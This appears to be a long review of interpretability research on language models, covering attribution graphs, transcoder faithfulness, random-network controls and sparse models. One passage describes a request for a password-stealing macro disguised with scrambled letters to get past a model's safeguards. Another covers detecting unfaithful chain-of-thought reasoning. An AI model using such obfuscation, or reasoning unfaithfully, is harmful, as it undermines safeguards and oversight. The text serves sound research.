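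For "Aunt Sally", the new graphs showed heads combining two heuristics, one that looks for any name and one that looks for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by attending from first names to the titles before them. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what the induction heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads would otherwise have compensated. The researchers did not study how position affects the match, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

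For the history question, the heads that find the answer attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active. They always do this to some extent, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at A or C shifted the model's answer, as the explanation predicts. The repair therefore explains how the model picked the option it had marked as correct. But the researchers could not work out how the model computed the "correct answer" features, and so how it identified the date. The features seem to draw on "1945" and on the words about the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

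QK attribution also revealed a mechanism that an ordinary graph would have missed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at "banana" fed into the judgement, and differences between those features did not explain the opposite answers. Different attention heads carried the information in each case. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another when they clash. The model showed no clear sign of first working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing the colours.

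Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model calculates the sum first.

These are a few selected cases. The method also explains attention scores more fully than it explains attention itself. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other word scored low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those low scores but have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

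*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, and finds some that correspond to categories of meaning and others that link related items. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, introduced an interactive tool for inspecting individual attention heads.

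### Error nodes that block the trace

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that steals passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active just before it answers. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what in the request triggered the refusal.

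The transcoder probably fails here because its training data contained little text like this. If so, graphs will tend to be least complete for strange inputs, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In their joint post with other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes also block the important circuits in many graphs that outside groups have built for open models.

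A larger transcoder helps, but with diminishing returns. In tests on the 18-layer model, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores more than adding features did.

Training the transcoders to reproduce the model's predictions did not help either. When researchers tried this on GPT-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the original's output more closely without its graphs becoming any easier to trace. The researchers did not pursue this approach, though they think a different balance between the two training goals might work better.

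### Features that are missing because they were suppressed

An attribution graph normally includes only active features. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about one feature in 128,000 is active at each token. This keeps the graph small, but sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature being inactive.

By default, attribution graphs leave out inactive features and the reasons they are inactive. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, the graph omits the "can't answer" features and what suppressed them. A graph for a made-up answer would omit the same information, even though the most important question there is often why the model did not decline.

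The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the missing features to the graph. This comparison works if someone already suspects what was suppressed and can write a matching prompt, but it gives up much of the method's main advantage, which is letting researchers explore a graph without a hypothesis.

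Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search that would switch off active features and record which inactive ones then become active. They had not built it, and the later joint post still lists finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

### Features that are too specific

Haiku's transcoder has no single "say during" feature. This is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrow features, perhaps one for each kind of context, replace a general one. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature responds in place of the general one in some cases. A feature for US cities, for example, might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

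Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general. The graphs for two prompts can contain different features even if the model handles both prompts in the same way. Grouping features into supernodes helps, but it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

The most obvious way to reduce error is to use a larger transcoder, but this makes feature splitting worse. As Ameisen and colleagues made their transcoders larger, reconstruction improved while the features for "during" became narrower. A smaller transcoder would produce broader features but leave more of the computation in error nodes.

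Matryoshka autoencoders might avoid this trade-off. They learn nested dictionaries, so broad and narrow features can coexist. The joint post left open whether the same idea would make transcoder graphs easier to interpret.

Better grouping might not be enough, because a transcoder can also break up a structure that doesn't naturally divide into separate features. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition, where other methods show numbers arranged in a helix but attribution graphs show a collection of lookup features.

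### Connections that hold for every prompt

Researchers also want a map of the connections that hold on all prompts. The raw weights between features are a poor guide to these connections because of interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, and some of their directions overlap by accident.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter it out by adjusting each raw weight V according to how often the two features are active together:

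adjusted weight = V × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over a large body of text. If the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights connected it to unrelated features. After the adjustment, far more of the top connections made sense, including one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

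The adjustment has two weaknesses. Some tiny raw weights become large only because the features often occur together, so the result reflects the text as well as the model's connections. It also removes suppression. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never appear together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero, as it does for an accidental overlap.

Restricting the map to a narrow subject, such as addition, works better. For refusals, Lindsey and colleagues found that general features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But even these maps include only connections that stay at one token position. To add connections through attention, researchers would also need to know which positions each head attends to and when, which they can't learn from the raw weights between features.

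### From one token to a chain of reasoning

Current models often write thousands of tokens and act over long sessions, so explaining a whole response would require thousands of graphs and some way to combine them.

The graphs also get larger as the text gets longer. Computing a full graph takes one backward pass through the model for each active feature. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 12,000-token text would have about 2.8 million. Researchers can save computation by tracing only the most influential features, but then they count everything untraced as error.

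Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, summarised attribution graphs in numbers instead of reading them. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, as it solved problems in written steps such as "15 + 7 = 22". They replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, built one graph for each step and measured properties such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the step was correct.

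The researchers tested it on made-up logic and arithmetic problems and on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each score in the table is the percent chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Problems | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
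|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its internal activity. The graphs clearly contain additional information about errors, but the classifier would still raise far too many false alarms to be useful on the word problems. It also transferred poorly: trained on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best other method, and trained on GSM8K, it did worse than chance on logic. Training on all three kinds of problem largely solved this for arithmetic and GSM8K, but performance on logic still suffered. A classifier like this may need examples of every kind of error it is meant to catch.

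In a few cases, Zhao and colleagues went beyond detecting a wrong step and found evidence of its cause. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. Both repairs are good evidence that single features can cause particular mistakes, but two examples do not show how often this method would work.

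The study excluded models trained to reason at length, because their searching and backtracking would have made individual steps harder to study. Such a method would be most useful for those models. Zhao and colleagues also say that their method takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in the model's written reasoning, which reduces the work. It combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence to help detect reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation.

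### Failures on real benchmarks

Most attribution-graph studies use short prompts that researchers wrote or selected for the study. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents in simulated apps), MATH (mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). The agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 input tokens.

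Their graphs are much coarser than those built with transcoders because each node is the model's entire internal state at one layer and token position. The graph shows where an influence came from but not which feature carried it. But the method needs no transcoder and can handle long inputs.

For each failure, the researchers looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have let the model continue correctly. They traced the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the network. One user had asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Tracing its preference for the comma over "and" showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had too little influence. In a larger model, the same word counted clearly against the comma.

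The researchers could use this approach on only 17% of the failures on GAIA2, about 20% on IFEval and EvalPlus, and 41% on MATH. The most common obstacle on IFEval and GAIA2 was that they could not find a single replacement token that would have led to a correct answer.

On every benchmark except MATH, most of the usable failures could be explained without a graph, by measuring how much each input token contributed. These failures usually happened because the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. Masking the most influential tokens, fewer than two on average, changed the wrong prediction in all 60 cases tested. This is good evidence that the method finds the words that matter, but little evidence of how the model processed them.

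A substantial share of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph. For example, one model began its approximation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 with 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Explaining this would require tracing how the model calculated the power, and a graph of whole internal states is too coarse for that.

Interpreting the results also took judgement. Two researchers each judged whether the method had explained a failure, and they agreed on 71% of IFEval cases but only about half of the MATH and EvalPlus cases. After they settled on clearer definitions, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases.

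The models in the study had at most eight billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes caused by overlooking one word. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the failures that build up over many steps, which may have no single wrong token to trace.

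## Do attribution graphs describe the steps the model really takes?

An attribution graph could have no error nodes and still be wrong about the steps the model takes. Its features belong to a transcoder that imitates the model, and an imitation can get the same results in a different way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and the list does not show which one was used.

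Researchers still sometimes infer mechanisms from matching outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares models of four sizes and finds one kind of circuit missing from the smallest. The replacement model for that size chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that a poor transcoder therefore can't explain the missing circuit. High agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the replacement model may choose the same token without reproducing the circuit that the original uses.

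### How a transcoder can learn the wrong steps

A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, so it is less free to use a different method from the model's. Olah notes that if two sorting programs had to hold the same data in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. But a transcoder can still compute a single layer's output differently from the model, as a small example shows.

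The network in the example outputs the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned features that matched these neurons almost exactly. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this input and writes all three answers at once, although the network has no such neuron. The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

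Suppose the extra feature writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, it correctly writes 1, 1 and 1. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature writes 0.9 three times. A graph built from this transcoder would wrongly show the second output depending on the first input.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in the same way as the layer it replaces. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty of

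‖J(MLP) v − J(transcoder) v‖²

averaged over random vectors v, which is much cheaper than comparing the full tables. In the toy example, this removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition probably adds many small responses that are not worth explaining.

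Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than per-layer ones to skip steps, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed a chain of mutually reinforcing Copenhagen and Denmark features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the model itself contains this chain. The per-layer graph does not prove that the chain exists in the model, because it also describes an imitation of the model. Suppressing the Denmark features partway through the model could help settle the question, since this should weaken the Copenhagen activity in later layers if the chain is real.

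*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that training can favour such shortcuts. In a toy model whose true steps are known, cross-layer transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. For example, a network might check whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then check whether both are true. If all four inputs are binary, only four of the 16 combinations pass both checks. A transcoder could learn one feature for each of those four and write the final answer directly.

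The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. Giving an active feature a second decoder vector of equal length makes this combined vector only about 1.4 times as long (the square root of 2), while activating a second, similar feature doubles the penalty. Skipping the intermediate feature therefore results in a smaller penalty. It is much harder to tell how often this happens in a production model, because nobody knows the true steps.

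### Do both models respond to a change in the same way?

Under Shabalin and Piotrowski's standard, which is stricter than matching outputs, changing a replacement model should have the same effect as changing the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs and replacement models against this standard in several ways.

Researchers first ablated each feature on a sample of 20 prompts and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. The graphs' influence scores predicted these changes best, followed by direct edges to the output and then the strength of a feature's activation.

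They then compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of ablating the first. Averaged over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all pairs of features correctly, from the weakest effect to the strongest, and 0 would mean that its ranking was no better than chance. So the graphs are fairly good at identifying which connections matter. But the measure ignores sign, so it does not test whether a graph correctly shows one feature as supporting or suppressing another. It also combines longer paths with direct edges, and this kind of experiment confirms direct edges almost automatically.

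In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues altered the activity at one token position in both the local replacement model and the original model, held attention fixed, and compared the effects on later layers. The error terms make the two models match exactly before any change, but they stay fixed afterwards, when the transcoder's actual errors may differ.

One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If both changes are the same size, the squared error relative to the real change is

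1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

so the two figures fit together. A prediction of no change at all would have an error of 1. The replacement model therefore gets much of the immediate effect right, but by no means all of it. More detailed results for the 18-layer research model put the similarity at around 0.6 to 0.8.

The errors compound over later layers. The predicted effect gradually becomes less accurate in direction, while its size can become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model uses fixed normalisation factors. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer but then grew slightly faster in the largest ones. A larger transcoder can therefore reconstruct the model's activity more accurately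 and still predict the effects of interventions less well.

### Experiments that could hardly fail

With attention fixed, suppressing a feature almost always weakens the next feature on its path, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this result is guaranteed if the intervention extends to the layer where the second feature reads from the residual stream. A transcoder with random weights would give the same result.

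Effects on the output are a better test because the original model's later layers have to produce them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about the Dallas prompt, where the Texas and California features belong to the transcoder but the original model produces the answer "Sacramento".

Even these effects can mislead. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about "dormant pathways", routes through a network that an intervention activates but the model does not normally use. Defenders of one intervention method replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable when control is the goal, but it doesn't show how the model reached "Austin" without an intervention. The risk of activating dormant pathways is probably greater when researchers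 activate features at several times their normal strength, as they did in some of the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe their own validation as very coarse. They usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. Choosing the layers with the largest effect also makes chance successes more likely. If an irrelevant group of features had a 10% chance of seeming to work at any one layer, ten independent attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one apparent success. Results at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real problem is smaller. Researchers could avoid it by choosing the layers on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

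### Several circuits that fit one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed. 85 of them gave the right answer every time. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

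Starting with an algorithm did not lead to a single explanation. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that could represent each gate. To test a match, they changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the two had a total of 159 different mappings to the neurons.

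As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

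These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Some of the explanations may also be compatible, because a network with redundant components can contain several circuits that each work on their own.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The table shows the output of the full network and of each circuit when the neurons outside the circuit are held at 0.

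| Neurons kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, either neuron alone reproduces the network's behavior perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are equally small. Only the interventions show that the full explanation must include both neurons.

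In a large model, the backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. Interventions also cannot always determine which algorithm a network uses. In the XOR case, for example, two algorithms passed every test.

Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem because they start with every active feature, not just the smallest set that works. Both A and B would therefore appear unless pruning removed one. But two transcoders can still produce rival explanations by dividing the same activity into different features, as in the two Copenhagen graphs.

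### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same kind of check to language models. If a method finds an explanation in a network with random weights, a similar finding in a trained network is weak evidence that the network learned anything.

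The simplest demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Parts of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but a second experiment was harder to dismiss. The researchers trained probes to predict sentiment from each layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks.

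The method calculates a p-value from the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are therefore enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

Trained layers did do better than random ones in some tests. The probes predicted parts of speech better from the middle layers of BERT than from the random networks. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers, so the comparison isolates what the trained layers add. In Pythia-160M, the final layers represented the locations of places significantly better than randomised layers did.

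In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested feature labels by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers replaced the trained model's token embeddings with noise, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test does detect some structure.

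In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to individual tokens, while features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A good description score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found learned features, though Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail to find them.

These experiments tested probes and feature labels, not attribution graphs. A network with random weights would not answer "Austin", so it could not pass the test in which new state features led to "Sacramento". The findings are a greater concern for parts of a graph that have plausible labels but that nobody has tested with an intervention.

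### What would a convincing test look like?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which inputs and interventions an explanation covers, report its error and uncertainty, and compare it with explicit alternatives. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them. Many of the suggested controls, such as randomising one block of a network, require no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which would include building an attribution graph but not the experiments that researchers use to confirm it.

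Published studies already meet part of this standard. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before intervening and tested planned rhymes on a random sample of poems, and the accounts of addition and line lengths led to successful predictions on new inputs. Some studies of open models also compared the chosen features with random ones. Lindsey and colleagues report in a joint post that other groups' versions of the method reproduced many of the original findings. Reproduction makes a software error less likely, but the new graphs also use transcoders and could have the same biases as the originals.

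This is good evidence for some individual steps. It is much weaker evidence that a typical graph is right, because the case studies are selected successes and researchers often adjusted the layers or strength of an intervention to suit the case. A better circuit score would not establish that a typical graph is right either, since such scores depend on the type of ablation. Compact proofs are not available for models of this size.

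A more convincing test of the Dallas circuit would use many cities that nobody had used to develop the explanation. Researchers would use some of them to choose the features, layers and strength of the intervention. For each remaining city, they would write down which capital they expected the model to name, then replace the features for the city's state with those for another state. As controls, they would make changes of the same size to random groups of active features. They would also repeat the test with features from a different transcoder, and count every failure, including cities for which the graph was unreadable.

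Such a test could show that the model can use a state feature to find the capital when given any of many cities. To find out how much the model normally relies on that route, researchers would also have to suppress the route through the state and the direct link from city to capital, first separately and then together, in case either is enough on its own.

Ameisen and colleagues set the much higher goal of accurately predicting how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

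## Would dividing networks into different parts make larger models explainable?

Transcoder features come from an approximation of the model, so an attribution graph may not show the model's own steps. Some researchers have therefore gone back to the model's weights and neurons. One team splits the weights in a new way, another trains networks to have few weights to explain, and several researchers now argue that ordinary neurons already work well enough as the parts. All three approaches produce parts that are easier to describe, but an end-to-end account also has to show how the parts compute an answer together.

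### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. If v is (1, 0) and u is (3, 1), the piece reads only the first number of its input, so it turns (2, 5) into (6, 2).

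A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so VPD looks for pieces with four properties. The pieces must add up to the original weights, apart from a small leftover term. The output on any given input should depend on as few pieces as possible. Removing any combination of the other pieces should leave that output unchanged. Each piece should also be simple, which training encourages by penalising pieces that are used on many inputs.

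A separately trained network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, as a causal importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the piece by a mask m, which can take any value in the range

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training penalises high importances and any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's. Some masks are random, and others come from an adversarial optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging masks.

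Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes every supposedly unneeded piece at once would not detect their effects. The adversary can remove just one and shift the logit by 5.

The adversary also discourages the kind of memorisation Olah observed in a toy transcoder. A decomposition could have a separate piece for each training example, with each piece producing the right output only for that example. This would work as long as all the other pieces stayed off, but fail once the adversary turned some of them on.

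Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small has. Earlier versions of parameter decomposition had never covered a whole language model. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average token needed 205.

Giving VPD more pieces to use did not make the pieces narrower. When the number available ranged from half to four times the original, VPD always used 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the features available to them, however many there were. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in small models.

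VPD also decomposes attention, which attribution graphs normally hold fixed. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both active on almost every token, make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention. No single head in this model is responsible for all the previous-token attention.

With only the pieces of the decomposition marked as needed, the model still predicted text only about as well as the original had 12% of the way through its training. The adversary can also do severe damage if it searches for long enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an adversary can combine many tiny accidental effects, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

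### Six pieces or 150?

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction, with and without an adversary:

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability when an adversary controls the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

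Four of the six pieces seem to carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to "lost", using attention in the last layer. The other two seem to detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

But the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, because the parts that favour other words are switched off. When the adversary turns some of those parts back on, the six pieces cannot suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the published research on circuits, since most searches do not use an adversary.

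The larger graph is more faithful, but nobody has explained it in full. For "The prince lost", the search with an adversary found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. The search without an adversary again found six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns by default.

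Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece of the model by hand. They found several pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the write direction of one of these to that of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers had also picked this task because the model had pieces devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that they understood what that piece does, but little evidence of how easily someone could edit more complicated behaviour.

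Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the model's output from one of their graphs without running the original model. An edge shows how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but not what would happen if the first piece were twice as active. The nonlinear steps between them could double the effect, cancel it or leave it the same. The graphs therefore don't fully explain how the model gets from input to output, even for a single sentence.

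### Training networks with very few weights

Researchers can train a network to be easier to understand instead of taking apart an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept across many dimensions.

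Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held the rest of the network at its average activity. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

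One circuit, with just 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first indicates a quotation mark of either kind, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the quoted text, the head therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the logit of the matching mark.

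Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect that one list is inside another.

Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets if the average is above 0.15, and with one if it is below. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average for a flat list, so the model should wrongly close that list with two.

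Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted mistakes on new kinds of input, which is strong evidence for it.

But Gao and colleagues chose these circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. A circuit that tracks whether a Python variable holds text or a set was only partly interpretable. Even the bracket circuit is less isolated than it looks, since its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

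### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Adding weights without increasing the number that are nonzero improves predictions and also makes circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore rule out using their method to train interpretable frontier models.

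They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at every layer. During training, runs that switched from one model to the other partway through also had to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. In another test, they changed a signal to make "return True" look like "while True", which needs a colon after it. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

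These experiments show that some sparse signals correspond to information the dense model uses, but not that the two models compute that information in the same way. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is an imitation and could get the same results by different steps.

Gao and colleagues propose using bridges for narrow but important topics, such as deception, rather than for everything a frontier model does. They also suggest building interpretable models as capable as GPT-3 (2020) to learn which kinds of circuits to look for in stronger models.

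It is also unclear how much of a sparse network people can understand beyond the selected circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and asked a language model to describe when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters near words such as "called" and "shouted".

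Each description was tested by restoring a removed weight only where the description applied. Suppose removing the weight increases the loss by 0.01. For the description to pass, restoring the weight in the described places must undo at least 0.0075 of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else can undo at most 0.0025. The description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether short descriptions of individual weights could predict when those weights matter on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues. In a sparse model trained on simple stories, they were reliable for 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. Better descriptions might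 raise these figures, but predicting when a weight matters is easier than explaining what it contributes.

### Does superposition explain mixed neurons?

Parameter decomposition and sparse training would be less necessary if ordinary neurons were already good units. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that they are, and disputes that superposition is why many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things.

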